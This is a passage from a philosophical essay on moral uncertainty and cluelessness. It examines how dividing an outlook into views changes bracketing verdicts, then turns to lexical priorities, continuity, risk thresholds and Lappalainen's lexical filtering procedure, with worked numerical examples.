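With four views, the options are comparable on three of the four sets of three. The gap is 19 to 112 without the loyalty-first view, 7 to 100 without the honesty-first view, and 2 to 62 without partial consequentialism. Without impartial consequentialism it is −31 to 2, which is indeterminate. The three comparable sets all favour leaking, and every smaller bracket-set is contained in at least one of them, so Elena must leak.

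DiGiovanni introduces the problem with the example of dividing virtue ethics into two views. If Elena makes only that division, the verdict doesn't change. The two halves together still favour reporting by 28, and adding consequentialism still makes the options incomparable, so both acts remain permissible. If she divides only consequentialism, she must leak. The impartial half can join virtue ethics without making the options incomparable, and this larger set favours leaking by at least 2. Virtue ethics alone, previously the only maximal set that favoured reporting, is then no longer maximal.

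The two descriptions might not be of the same outlook. If the weights are degrees of belief, someone who is 60 percent confident in a compromise between partial and impartial concern has a different opinion from someone who thinks one of the two extremes is probably right. The numbers add up to the same total, but the first person rejects both extremes. A defender of bracketing can therefore say that Elena has changed her mind, so a change of verdict is unsurprising.

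This defence is less convincing if the weights measure importance within a single pluralist outlook. Suppose consequentialism contributes a weighted gap of +1 to +5 in favour of leaking and virtue ethics contributes −2. Each view alone is again a maximal bracket-set, so both acts are permissible. Elena now divides these totals into their component considerations. The consequentialist total combines long-run welfare, at −1.2 to +2.8, with the welfare of the product's present users, at +2.2. The virtue-ethical total combines honesty, at +0.5, with loyalty, at −2.5.

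The maximal bracket-sets are now two triples, one leaving out loyalty and the other leaving out long-run welfare. Without loyalty, leaking is better by 1.5 to 5.5. Without long-run welfare, it is better by 2.2 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 0.2. Leaking is better on both, so only leaking is permissible. Elena accepted all four considerations before she listed them, and their sizes have not changed.

Someone could still object that the welfare of present users is only part of what a consequentialist cares about, not a view. Writers on moral uncertainty do not generally insist on this distinction. MacAskill and colleagues write that the "theories" in their framework could just as well be partly specified theories, or single considerations such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Counting these as theories is harmless when summing across views, but bracketing needs a stricter account of what counts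 as a view.

DiGiovanni leaves the extent of the problem to future work. He thinks his main result is safe because, however one divides an outlook, the views that forbid obviously wrong acts, such as kicking a puppy, should outweigh any that recommend them. That is plausible for finer and finer divisions, but it can fail for coarser ones. If someone put conscience and every other ordinary moral view into one unit with her clueless view, that unit might have no verdict, and a single perverse view outside it could then determine what she should do.

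### Grouping views by their content

Jim Buhler raised a similar worry in the comments on DiGiovanni's proposal. In his example, Antonia has found a way to reduce animal suffering in the near term. She is torn between a long-term view L, on which the far-future effects dominate and leave her clueless, and a near-term view N, on which she should set those effects aside and intervene.

Brian agrees with Antonia about everything except that he divides L into three parts, each of which relies on a best guess about the long-term effects. The intervention is bad on L1, which assumes that only suffering matters (negative utilitarianism), and on L2, which gives suffering extra weight but also counts happiness. It is good on L3, classical utilitarianism. Nuutti shares this outlook but keeps L1 separate and groups L2, L3 and N into a unit called O, on which we are clueless overall about whether the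 intervention is good. Antonia sets aside L and intervenes, while Nuutti sets aside O and does not intervene.

Buhler gives no numbers. The example requires at least one weight or gap to be inexact, because otherwise L1, L2 and L3 would have an exact sum and L would not be clueless. It works if the three friends cannot say how much is at stake on classical utilitarianism compared with the other views. Suppose the weighted gaps in favour of intervening are −2 for L1, −2 for L2, anywhere from +0.5 to +8 for L3, and +1 for N.

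| | Units | Maximal bracket-sets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonia | L (−3.5 to +4), N (+1) | N | Intervene |
| Brian | L1, L2, L3, N | L1 + L2 + N (−3); L3 + N (+1.5 to +9) | Either |
| Nuutti | L1 (−2), O (−0.5 to +7) | L1 | Do not intervene |

The three divisions give three different verdicts. Buhler suggested a reply on DiGiovanni's behalf, which later discussion has attributed to DiGiovanni himself. The reply is that L1, L2 and L3 share principles about how to form beliefs or make decisions, so L is a real normative view even though its moral theory is imprecise. L2, L3 and N, by contrast, share nothing that would justify grouping them against L1. On this criterion, views belong in one unit only if they share normative content, and it is not enough that they agree on a verdict or happen to cancel out.

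The criterion rules out units assembled just to get a desired answer, but it does not settle whether a shared moral theory should take priority over shared principles for forming beliefs or making decisions. Antonia groups views by how they treat evidence about the far future. Nuutti could reply that O contains the views on which happiness counts for something, provided that N is combined with a moral theory of that kind. This is shared moral content, which L1 lacks.

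Elena's four considerations raise the same difficulty. She could divide them into what she owes to people she has dealings with (the product's users and her employer) and what she owes to everyone (honesty and concern for long-run welfare). Many moral philosophers would recognise this as a distinction between special and general obligations. The special obligations contribute 2.2 − 2.5 = −0.3, and the general ones contribute between −0.7 and +3.3. Only the special obligations give a ranking of the options, so Elena must now report the flaw internally. She reached the opposite verdict when she listed the considerations separately, yet both divisions seem to respect shared content.

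Nearly identical views create another problem. Suppose a council has promised to build a dam. It is unsure how often the river floods, and the probability of frequent floods could be anything from 0 to 1. The weighted gaps in favour of building are as follows.

| | Frequent floods | Rare floods |
|---|---|---|
| Promise-keeping | +2 | +2 |
| Animal welfare | −9 | −1 |
| Prioritarianism | +10 | −10 |
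| All three | +3 | −9 |

No two of these views together yield a comparison of the options, and neither do all three. Promise-keeping alone favours building the dam and animal welfare alone opposes it, so the council may build it or not. Now suppose the council divides prioritarianism into two versions, each contributing +5 if floods are frequent and −5 if they are rare. Promise-keeping, animal welfare and either one of these versions total −2 if floods are frequent and −4 if they are rare. The two sets of three formed this way are the only maximal bracket-sets, and both count against building the dam, so the council must not build it.

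If the two versions are identical, the shared-content criterion can treat them as one view and avoid the change. But they might differ slightly in how much priority they give to the worst off, so that one contributes ±5.1 and the other ±4.9. They are then different theories, and keeping them separate rules out the dam. Any smaller difference would also rule it out, but if the versions are identical, the council may build. A criterion that merges only identical views therefore lets the decision depend on an arbitrarily small disagreement. Merging similar views as well would require a threshold for similarity.

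### Requiring every legitimate division to agree

If there are several reasonable ways to divide an outlook into views, a person could accept a verdict only if it holds under every legitimate division. Ameenah proposed this rule on 17 August 2026 in an entry for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online event for responses to DiGiovanni's work. Ameenah models the rule on the treatment of vague beliefs, where every probability distribution in the representor has to agree.

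On this proposal, a division is legitimate if the views within each unit share a moral theory, epistemic principles and a decision theory. The person must also adopt this standard before she looks at the choice she faces, which prevents her from designing units to suit a conclusion.

In Elena's case, the rule permits both acts. Leaking is the only permissible act when she uses four views, but not when she uses two, so reporting is not ruled out under every division. The council may likewise build the dam or not, however similar the two versions of prioritarianism are. In both cases, the rule removes a verdict that depended on a questionable choice of units. It also avoids the sudden change in the dam case, if both ways of treating the two versions are legitimate.

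However, Ameenah's definition of legitimacy needs work. Two views that share all three components are the same view, so read literally, the definition allows only the finest division. There would then be no other division to check a verdict against, and the council would again have to reject the dam because of a tiny difference between two versions of one theory. Ameenah must intend something looser, having conceded in the post that the standard does not pick out a unique division and called this its weakest point. But a looser standard may admit both Nuutti's grouping and Elena's division into special and general obligations.

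Ameenah accepts that the proposal yields fewer verdicts. Adding a legitimate division can remove a verdict but never create one, so the more divisions a person takes seriously, the less guidance she gets. Ameenah expects the prohibition on obviously wrong acts to survive, because the views that condemn such acts do so however one divides those views. Its survival also requires a standard for legitimate divisions that is strict enough to rule out grouping those views in one unit with a clueless view.

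Ameenah also argues that the rule undermines DiGiovanni's tentative case for neartermism, the position that people should choose actions by their near-term effects. Ameenah objects that DiGiovanni dismisses the reasons for focusing on the far future as a single block. He mentions a decision rule by Jesse Clifton that could in principle support long-term projects despite imprecise probabilities, and Ameenah thinks it should count as a separate view.

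This argument is weaker than the general proposal. DiGiovanni separately considers several possible grounds for long-term projects, including precise beliefs, comparisons of imprecise expected values, and direct intuition. He sets Clifton's rule aside because he thinks reasonable beliefs about the far future are too vague for it to apply, and Clifton agrees. If they are right, making the rule a separate view would add another view with no verdict.

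The rule raises a more serious question about the original choice between A and B, which the near-term view settles in favour of A by a weighted gap of only 1. A view can be clueless as a whole and still have parts that are not, as Brian's division of L illustrates. Suppose one legitimate part of the clueless view favours B by exactly 5, and the rest is indeterminate, with a range of hundreds in each direction. The near-term view and the new part then form a maximal bracket-set that favours B by 4, so A is no longer the verdict under every division.

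The recommendation to choose A is safe if no part of the clueless view determinately favours B, either alone or together with other parts. DiGiovanni believes that classical and suffering-focused utilitarians are both clueless about the far future, because neither can foresee many of the possibilities that would matter. If so, the obvious division into those two views would not change the verdict. Showing that the verdict for A is robust would also require checking the other legitimate divisions, including combinations of parts that are each clueless on their own.

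## Finding lexical priorities among one's values

A person can defensibly divide her outlook by content in several ways, and which one she chooses can change what she should do. Lappalainen's lexical filtering instead uses divisions that may already exist in her outlook, at the points where she refuses to trade one value for another. One value has lexical priority over a second if no gain in the second makes up for any loss in the first. The term refers to how dictionaries order words, by the first letter and then by the second only where the first letters match. Each level of such an order is a rank, which may contain one value or several that she trades off against each other.

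### The trade-off test

A person can begin looking for a lexical break between two values by considering outcomes that are certain. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses the choice between killing an innocent person and giving some number of people a mild, brief headache each. Some people would choose the headaches however many there were, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called the principle behind this choice "obviously true". Anyone who would kill to prevent a trillion headaches places lives and headaches on the same lexical rank.

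However, someone who would never accept a certain death to prevent any number of certain headaches may still not have a lexical break between the two. Suppose one headache has a value of −1, two have a total of −1½, three a total of −1¾, and so on, so that the total approaches −2 but never reaches it. If a death has a value of −2, no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But a 10 percent chance of a death has an expected value of −0.2, which is better than a single certain headache, so someone with these values would accept a 10 percent chance of killing one person to spare another a headache. Her values contain a lexical break only if she would also refuse to add any probability of a death, however small, for any reduction in headaches, however large.

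Not everyone uses the word this strictly. Knutsson (2016) counts the case of the shrinking headaches as a kind of lexicality, though he acknowledges that some philosophers would call it "superiority". He also distinguishes strong lexicality between bads, on which any amount of the worse one outweighs every amount of the other, from weak lexicality, on which only a large enough amount does. For example, someone might accept a minute of torture, but not a year of torture, to spare the whole world mild discomfort. Torture and discomfort would still trade off when the torture is brief. To put her two values in separate ranks, she would have to describe the higher one more narrowly, perhaps as avoiding torture that lasts beyond a certain point.

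### Continuity and utility vectors

Someone who refuses every such risk violates the continuity axiom, also known as the Archimedean axiom. It is one of four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximizing expected utility. The others are completeness (any two prospects are comparable), transitivity, and independence, which means that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, does not change their order. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state continuity as follows, where ≿ means "is at least as good as" and ≈ means "is exactly as good as":

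if p ≿ q ≿ r, then for some probability α between 0 and 1, αp + (1 − α)r ≈ q

Let p be a painless evening, q a headache and r a death. According to the axiom, there is some α at which the person is indifferent between a headache for sure and a gamble with probability α of a painless evening and 1 − α of a death. If she has a lexical break, no such α exists. She prefers the headache whenever α is below 1, because the gamble then carries some risk of a death, and she prefers the gamble when α is exactly 1, because she is then sure of a painless evening.

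It is debatable whether this is irrational. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) connects the continuity axiom with an old assumption in economics, that people will always give up some of one good for enough of another. It reports the complaint that theorists adopted the axiom more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way.

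Lappalainen also argues for lexical breaks. Suppose a utilitarian prefers the more beautiful of two worlds that contain equal welfare. If her values are continuous, she must be willing to give up some tiny amount of welfare for some amount of beauty. If she refuses any such trade, she can keep her preference only by ranking beauty lexically below welfare. Similarly, someone with continuous values who wants to live longer cannot prefer red socks to green ones unless she would give up some tiny probability of immortality to get the red ones.

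This shows that a lexical break is coherent and lets people care about minor things without giving up anything major for them. But many people would sacrifice a little of something major for something minor. Anyone who drives to a shop for red socks has accepted a slightly higher risk of dying on the way, and a city that commissions a statue could have spent the money on its clinics. Such people can have both the major and the minor preference on a single rank.

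In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what happens without continuity. If a person's preferences satisfy the other three axioms, expected utility can still represent them, but each prospect gets a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single number:

EU(A) = (EU₁(A), EU₂(A), …)

Each entry is an ordinary expected value, and all entries are calculated with the same probabilities. A is better than B if A's vector has the larger number at the first entry where the two vectors differ. If there are n possible consequences, a vector needs at most n − 1 entries.

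Suppose a council is choosing a bridge and puts welfare lexically above beauty.

| | Expected welfare | Expected beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bridge | 100 | 2 |
| Arched bridge | 100 | 9 |
| Grand bridge | 99.9 | 500 |

The plain and arched bridges tie on welfare, so the arched bridge ranks higher because it is more beautiful. The grand bridge comes last because its welfare is slightly lower, and it would even if its beauty were 5 million. No fixed exchange rate can reproduce this ranking for every possible bridge. If the council counted each unit of welfare as 10,000 units of beauty, the grand bridge would score 999,500 and the arched one 1,000,009, which is the right order. But a grand bridge with a beauty of 1,100 would score 1,000,100 and rank first. A higher exchange rate would only raise the amount of beauty it needed to do so.

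Giving the higher value infinite weight does not work either. In an example from Smith, a doctor can treat a fatal disease with either of two drugs, one with a 0.2 probability of killing the patient and the other with a 0.01 probability. If a death is infinitely bad, both drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, so the doctor may use either. If values are vectors instead, a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). The drugs then have expected values of (−0.2, 0) and (−0.01, 0), so the doctor should use the safer one.

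### Testing the normative domains

The obvious places to look for breaks are between normative domains, the different kinds of consideration that can favour an option. Duties are a natural candidate for priority over benefits. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Immanuel Kant on keeping promises and Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent, who both held that no benefit could justify breaking the rule. Many people would agree with Anscombe when the person is certain to be innocent. But any court that convicts people will sometimes convict an innocent person, so someone who supports having courts accepts some added risk of punishing the innocent for the sake of public safety. To keep the break, she needs a narrower duty, such as a duty not to convict a particular person whom she knows to be innocent.

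People disagree about whether welfare or beauty takes priority. Lappalainen would not trade any welfare for beauty. Derek Parfit suggested that losing Mozart's music would be a change for the worse, whatever quantity of lesser goods we gained in return. Huemer applies this to a donor choosing between an anti-poverty charity, which helps people whose lives are barely worth living, and an art school. If even the smallest chance of a masterpiece takes priority, all charitable money should go to art, because almost anyone has some chance of producing one with enough training. Few of Parfit's sympathisers would accept that, which suggests that they value great art enormously but give neither art nor welfare absolute priority over the other.

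Morality and self-interest are a more complicated case, because many philosophers hold that moral reasons override all others. The way people assign blame gives this view some support. When we blame a man for breaking a serious promise because he could make money by doing so, we seem to imply that he had decisive reason to keep it. If he replies that breaking it was wrong but well worth doing, we do not usually think he has answered the charge.

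However, this supports only the claim that people should never do what is morally wrong, all things considered. It does not show a lexical break between other people's interests and one's own, since a person's own interests may help determine what is wrong. Alice, who had £20 to spend on a restaurant meal or on bed nets, may be allowed an occasional meal out because never having one would be too great a sacrifice. If so, she weighs her interests against the children's on a single scale before she reaches a moral verdict.

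A lexical break would require the much stronger claim that every moral reason, however slight, outweighs any amount of self-interest. This is hard to believe, because it implies that a person who had promised to return a library book on Friday would have to give up a career, if necessary, to keep her word. She would also have to stay at home all week if going out raised her chance of forgetting by even one in a million.

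Some philosophers reject the weaker claim too. Bernard Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art. Williams suggested that we have reason to be grateful that not everyone puts morality first. Susan Wolf argued that someone who was as morally good as possible would have to give up much of what makes a life attractive. These arguments are controversial, but people who find them persuasive have even less reason to rank morality lexically above their other values.

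Breaks can also occur within a domain. Huemer notes that John Stuart Mill, on the usual reading, put intellectual pleasures above any quantity of sensory ones, and presumably did so for a person's own pleasures as well as other people's. Someone who agreed with Mill would have two ranks within self-interest. She must therefore test the particular values she holds, rather than treat each domain as a single rank.

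### Are the ranks there to be found?

Lappalainen regards discontinuity as a fact about a person's values and not a modelling choice. If this is right, lexical ranks have an advantage over the normative views used in bracketing, which can be divided or merged without any change in what the person cares about. The council above did not have to decide whether welfare and beauty counted as one unit or two, because its refusal to trade them already made them two. Lappalainen accepts that some people may find no discontinuity in their values. They would have only one rank, so lexical filtering would add nothing to an ordinary comparison.

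Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives the claim some mathematical support. Fishburn shows that the intervals between better and worse prospects in a person's preferences fall into equivalence classes that account for the hierarchy of ranks. Roughly, two intervals belong to the same class if a chance of one can offset a chance of the other. The person's preferences therefore determine where the breaks between ranks are, even if they leave some freedom in how to describe what lies below each break.

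An ordered list of criteria doesn't always indicate a break, though. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves that any complete and transitive preference can be represented as a lexicographic list of yes-or-no criteria. For example, a tenant who ranks eight flats by rent alone could first check whether a flat is among the four cheapest, then whether it is in the cheaper half of its group of four, and finally whether it is the cheaper of its pair. These three criteria reproduce her ranking exactly, even though she cares only about rent.

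Her list is a modelling choice, since she could have used the rents themselves. Her attitude to risk distinguishes it from a list of ranks. She would presumably accept a tiny chance of getting the fifth-cheapest flat instead of the fourth in return for a good chance of getting the cheapest, so her preferences are continuous and she has one rank. Lappalainen's claim still holds despite Mandler's result, as long as people identify ranks by refusals to trade, including refusals to trade small risks, and not by the order in which they consider things.

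Whether people can reliably find their own breaks is a separate question. Lappalainen reports being able to name nine ranks before losing strong intuitions about which trade-offs are acceptable. Buhler asked whether this really included a lexical preference for beauty over whatever came next. Lappalainen answered that beauty belonged to a general aesthetic rank, which was the lowest, below welfare, duty, virtue and some self-interest.

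Nine ranks require eight breaks, and at each break the person must be unwilling to accept any loss in the higher value for any gain in the lower one. Some philosophers, including Alastair Norcross and John Broome, doubt that we have reliable intuitions about very large numbers. Knutsson quotes Parfit's reply that even if we cannot imagine such numbers, "we understand the belief that there is no number" large enough. That is true, but we can understand a belief without having good grounds for it. Someone who feels that no amount of beauty could compensate for a headache may only be failing to imagine enough beauty. The trade-off test has a definite answer if her values are definite, but the answer she reports is fallible evidence of those values.

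### Tiny risks to the higher value

It also seems impossible to live by the test's results. If a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1), driving to the pharmacy for a friend with a headache, with a one in 10 million chance of killing someone, is (−0.0000001, 0). Staying at home and leaving the friend with the headache is (0, −1), which is better. Staying at home would still be better if a million people had headaches. Yet people drive for much less important reasons, such as to buy chocolate, an example mentioned in *Duty and Doubt*.

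Huemer argues that a defender of lexical priority has only three options. She can let every risk count, however small, in which case almost nothing is permissible. If keeping promises comes first, for example, any act might break a promise she has forgotten making. She can apply the priority only when she is certain of the harm, but then it will almost never apply. Or she can set a threshold and allow benefits to outweigh any risk below it.

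He objects to thresholds because acts that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. If the threshold is 1 percent, two independent acts that each have a 0.9 percent chance of killing an innocent person are both below it, but together they have about a 1.8 percent chance of killing at least one. Applying the threshold to a whole series of acts would make it far too strict. If a court convicted people only when they had a 0.001 percent chance of being innocent, the chance that it had convicted at least one innocent person would still exceed 1 percent after just over a thousand convictions.

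Applying the threshold separately to each potential victim has even stranger results. Suppose a soldier may not impose a risk of more than 10 percent on any innocent person. He can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant, or by destroying a city chosen at random from ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10 percent, so the rule forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying the city.

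In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) offers the best-known reply on behalf of lexical priority. He proposes that people ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes when making a decision. The threshold can vary with the stakes and the time available. If it is one in 5 million, the fatal accident is ignored and the drive to the pharmacy becomes (0, 0), which is better than leaving the friend with a headache.

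This is how sensible people behave, but it makes the verdict depend on what counts as one outcome. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills, all painkillers except for ten that are poisoned. The probability of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the probability of handing over any particular one is one in 10 million, so someone who treats the ten poisoned pills as ten outcomes can ignore them all. If she also treats each painkiller as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold and she has none left on which to base a decision.

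Lee-Stronach anticipates this collapse and suggests ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the most likely one. This guarantees that at least one outcome remains, but the verdict still depends on how the outcomes are described. Getting a particular poisoned pill is extremely improbable compared with getting some painkiller or other, but exactly as probable as getting any particular painkiller.

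Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal, meaning they would require special explanation, instead of those that are improbable. A driver may ignore the risk of a fatal accident on a short, sober drive in a well-maintained car, because such an accident would call for an explanation, such as failed brakes or a sudden collapse. Someone taking a pill from a pile that contains some poisoned ones may not ignore the risk of poison, because picking a poisoned pill would need no special explanation. A group of outcomes is only as abnormal as its least abnormal member, so if an outcome can't be ignored, at least one of its parts can't be ignored either, however it is divided.

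This removes the dependence on description but has a serious drawback. One poisoned pill among 10 million could not be ignored, however many headaches the others would cure, while a driver could ignore an accident more probable than picking that pill. Lexical priority then still forbids ordinary benefits whenever the risk comes from something like a lottery. A person who prefers Lee-Stronach's threshold has to decide what counts as a single outcome, and so faces a version of the problem that her ranks were supposed to avoid.

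One can also answer Huemer without a threshold. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, by Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach, defends moral absolutism using orthodox expected utility theory. Smith attributes to them the idea behind the shrinking headaches, where each further headache adds less badness and the total never reaches that of a death. The drive to the pharmacy is then easy to justify. One drawback is that the same headache matters less if many other people already have one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues more generally that, given modest further assumptions, the superiority of one good over another is incompatible with ignoring people whom a choice does not affect. A more immediate drawback for someone looking for ranks is that orthodox expected utility theory includes continuity, so this reply keeps the refusal to trade lives for headaches under certainty by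 giving up the lexical break.

### Chains of small trade-offs

Even if the problem of risk has a solution, a series of modest trade-offs may undermine a break. Gustaf Arrhenius's version of this argument, which Knutsson adapts from goods to bads, uses a sequence of pains from torture to mild discomfort, each slightly milder than the one before. Suppose some amount of torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Then the sequence must contain a first pain of which no amount is as bad as that amount of torture. Enough of the pain just before it is at least as bad as the torture, and so is worse than any amount of the milder pain. The break between torture and discomfort therefore implies a break between two pains that are almost the same.

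Wlodek Rabinowicz is not troubled by this conclusion, but others have tried to weaken it. The argument assumes that any two amounts of pain are comparable. Without this assumption, it shows only that for some amount of the worse pain, no amount of its milder neighbour is worse. This is easier to accept, because large amounts of the two may be incomparable. Justin Klocksiem thinks there is a real threshold where discomfort turns into pain, while Mozaffar Qizilbash appeals to the vagueness of words like "serious" to deny that the break must fall between two neighbours.

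Erik Carlson objects that calling every step small begs the question. In his example, a life with only one or two kinds of good, such as pleasure, can always become slightly better with more of the same, but it can become very good only by gaining new kinds, such as friendship or knowledge. Adding a new kind of good may be a large improvement even if it looks like a small change.

Carlson's reply is more convincing for breaks between different values than for breaks along a single scale such as intensity of pain. No obvious sequence of slight changes turns a broken promise into a headache. But chains of trade-offs can connect different values through intermediate ones. Suppose a person would give up a day of health for 10 days of comfort, a day of comfort for 10 days in pleasant surroundings, and a day in pleasant surroundings for 10 days with a beautiful view. If her preferences are transitive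 and these rates stay constant, she would give up a day of health for 1,000 days with the view. So she can't consistently claim that health is lexically prior to beauty.

She could reject one of the trades, and the break would then lie there. Anyone who reports several ranks should therefore look for such chains of trades between them. If she compares health with a view directly, she may firmly refuse to trade between them, but drop that refusal once she considers the steps in between.

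### The rarity of exact ties

Lower-ranked values also need chances to affect a person's choices. With precise probabilities, such chances are rare, because a person consults the second entry of a vector only when the first entries are exactly equal. Two bridges will almost never have exactly the same expected welfare, since one will be slightly quicker to cross or slightly more likely to ice over. Even a difference in the tenth decimal place settles the choice, regardless of beauty. Lappalainen calls lexically lower values essentially "free" because acting on them never means giving up anything of higher rank, but for someone with precise beliefs this is mainly because they so rarely affect the choice.

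Ties are more common when the higher value has only a few possible levels. Blume and colleagues describe an investor who first minimizes the probability of ruin and then maximizes expected wealth. If several portfolios carry no risk of ruin, they tie on the first criterion, and the investor chooses among them by expected wealth. Duties might produce ties in the same way, since many options break no promise and harm nobody. But in practice most options carry some tiny risk of breaking a duty, and these risks are seldom identical. Ignoring very small risks, as Lee-Stronach recommends, would restore many ties.

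One could also treat options as tied when they are close enough at the higher rank. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm that allows each objective some such slack. But closeness is not transitive, so this rule can rank options in a cycle. Suppose the council ignores differences in welfare of up to 0.5, and three bridges have vectors of (100, 1), (99.6, 2) and (99.2, 3). The second beats the first on beauty and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third on welfare, because the difference of 0.8 is too large to ignore.

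Lower-ranked values matter in many more choices when beliefs are vague. If a donor's probability distributions give different answers about which of two charities is better for welfare, she can't rank them by welfare. But the charities are then incomparable rather than equally good, and Hausner's rule moves to the next entry only when options are exactly equal. Lappalainen's proposal therefore needs an additional principle that lets the donor use her lower-ranked values when options are incomparable on a higher one.

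## Filtering options rank by rank

Lappalainen adds the tie-breaking principle, which applies when several options are still permissible at one rank, whether they tie there or are incomparable. The person compares these options at the next rank and drops any that is determinately worse there than another. Lappalainen proposed the resulting procedure, lexical filtering, in August 2026.

### The procedure

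If a person's beliefs are vague, each distribution in her representor gives each option a vector of expected values, one for each rank. Two options can then be compared in a table with a row for each rank and a column for each distribution. Suppose a council that puts welfare lexically above beauty is choosing between two flood barriers, A and B. Its evidence about future rainfall is too weak to support a single distribution, so it uses two. A's expected welfare is 10 on the first and 5 on the second, while B's is 7 on both. A's expected beauty is 3 on the first and 6 on the second, while B's is 2 on both. Each cell in the table is A's expected value minus B's.

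| | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare (rank 1) | 10 − 7 = +3 | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| Beauty (rank 2) | 3 − 2 = +1 | 6 − 2 = +4 |

The council proceeds as follows.

1. Start with every option on the menu and the highest rank.
2. Remove each option that is determinately worse at this rank than another remaining option. For Lappalainen, this means that it is behind on at least one distribution and ahead on none.
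3. Take the survivors to the next rank and repeat step 2.
4. Stop after the last rank and choose any option that is left.

In symbols, if M₀ is the whole menu, the options left after rank i are

Mᵢ = {a ∈ Mᵢ₋₁ : no b ∈ Mᵢ₋₁ is determinately better than a at rank i}

Neither barrier is determinately worse for welfare, so both pass the first rank. A is more beautiful on both distributions, so the council removes B and must build A. The council would remove a third barrier with an expected welfare of 6 and 4 at the first rank, however beautiful, because A is better for welfare on both distributions.

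At least one option always survives if the menu is finite, but an infinite menu can leave none. If the council could always gain a little more welfare by making a barrier one centimetre higher, every barrier would be determinately worse than a higher one, and step 2 would remove them all. Lappalainen excludes such menus by assumption.

Lappalainen compares filtering with a rival rule, SLD, under which a person moves down a rank only if the options tie exactly. A and B do not tie on welfare, so under SLD the comparison stops there and the council may build either. The two rules give the same result whenever beliefs are precise. When the results differ, SLD still permits whatever filtering selects, so the dispute is whether it would be a mistake for the council to build B.

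### From exact ties to indeterminacy

Lappalainen's main argument for moving down is that the council still cares about beauty, and welfare gives it no reason to disregard beauty. The council has already removed every barrier that is determinately worse for welfare than another on the menu, so acting on beauty now cannot lead it to choose one. If it built B, it would give up beauty on both distributions without a determinate gain in welfare.

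A tradition in decision theory supports this approach. Stewart (2015), in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, describes admissible options as those that a person's beliefs and values do not rule out, and secondary and tertiary criteria can then narrow them down. On this view, the council can consider beauty once it finds that welfare rules out neither A nor B, even if it has not judged them equally good for welfare.

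Lappalainen also mentions an alternative principle, suggested by the AI model Claude Opus 5, that leads to filtering rather than SLD. Under this principle, two options can both be permissible only if neither is determinately worse than the other at any rank. SLD violates this by permitting B. But a council that filtered by beauty first and welfare second would also satisfy the principle, so it supports using every rank but not in any particular order.

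The main argument depends heavily on the word "determinately". Lappalainen accepts that, by the higher value, it is indeterminate whether using the lower value to narrow the options makes things worse. On the second distribution, building A results in 2 fewer units of welfare. The difficulty is clearer if we take the distributions one at a time. Welfare would lead the council to choose A if it had only the first distribution, and B if it had only the second. Beauty would play no part in either choice, yet it decides the choice when the council has both distributions.

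The seriousness of this objection depends on what the representor describes. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes someone who is committed to a single distribution but cannot identify it from someone who recognises several as permissible. If the council is committed to a single distribution, one of those in the representor is its real opinion, and beauty should have no influence according to that opinion. If the council recognises several as permissible, it has no hidden opinion for beauty to override, so the objection is weaker.

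The small improvement test raises another doubt. Suppose engineers add 2.9 units of welfare to B on both distributions. A is now better than B by 0.1 units on the first distribution and worse by 4.9 on the second. The welfare comparison is still indeterminate, so the council must still build A. A council that refuses to trade welfare for beauty therefore rejects B on grounds of beauty, even after B has become much better for welfare.

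The amount at stake does not matter either. If the −2 in the table were −2 million, the council would still have to build A. *Choice via Ownership Rules* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a child chooses when the stakes are low and a parent takes over when they are high. Under filtering, the lower value can decide a choice even when the stakes for the higher value are enormous, if it is indeterminate which option is better by the higher value.

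These objections show that "tie-breaking" is a misleading name for beauty's role here. They are less effective as a defence of SLD, under which the council may build A for any reason or none. If the council may choose A by tossing a coin, it can hardly be wrong to choose A for its greater beauty. It is harder to show that the council must choose A, since beauty would then have to make it wrong to choose an option that might be better for welfare.

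### Levi's use of a second criterion

Isaac Levi had long defended choosing in two steps. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he argued that a rational act need not be optimal, only admissible. The first step keeps the options he calls E-admissible, which have the highest expected value on at least one distribution. The second selects among them by maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case.

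The first step is stricter than Lappalainen's. In an example from Levi, a person can accept one of two gambles or decline both, and the probability of the event could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 55 | −45 |
| Second gamble | −45 | 55 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

If the event has probability x, the first gamble has an expected value of 100x − 45 and the second has 55 − 100x. Declining is best only if x is at most 0.45 and at least 0.55, which is impossible, so declining is not E-admissible. It survives Lappalainen's step 2 because neither gamble is better than declining on every distribution. If these numbers measured welfare and declining were the most beautiful option, filtering would select declining, even though no distribution makes it best for welfare.

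Elliott Thornley used a related point in the essay that won the competition on cluelessness. Aldred and Tremlett report that, under standard assumptions, if an option is not best on any probability distribution, some random mixture of the other options beats it. Here, tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles has an expected value of 5 whether or not the event happens. Someone who counted the coin toss as an option would therefore rule out declining at the first rank. But this repair is not always available. Levi thinks choices in which people can use every such mixture are the exception.

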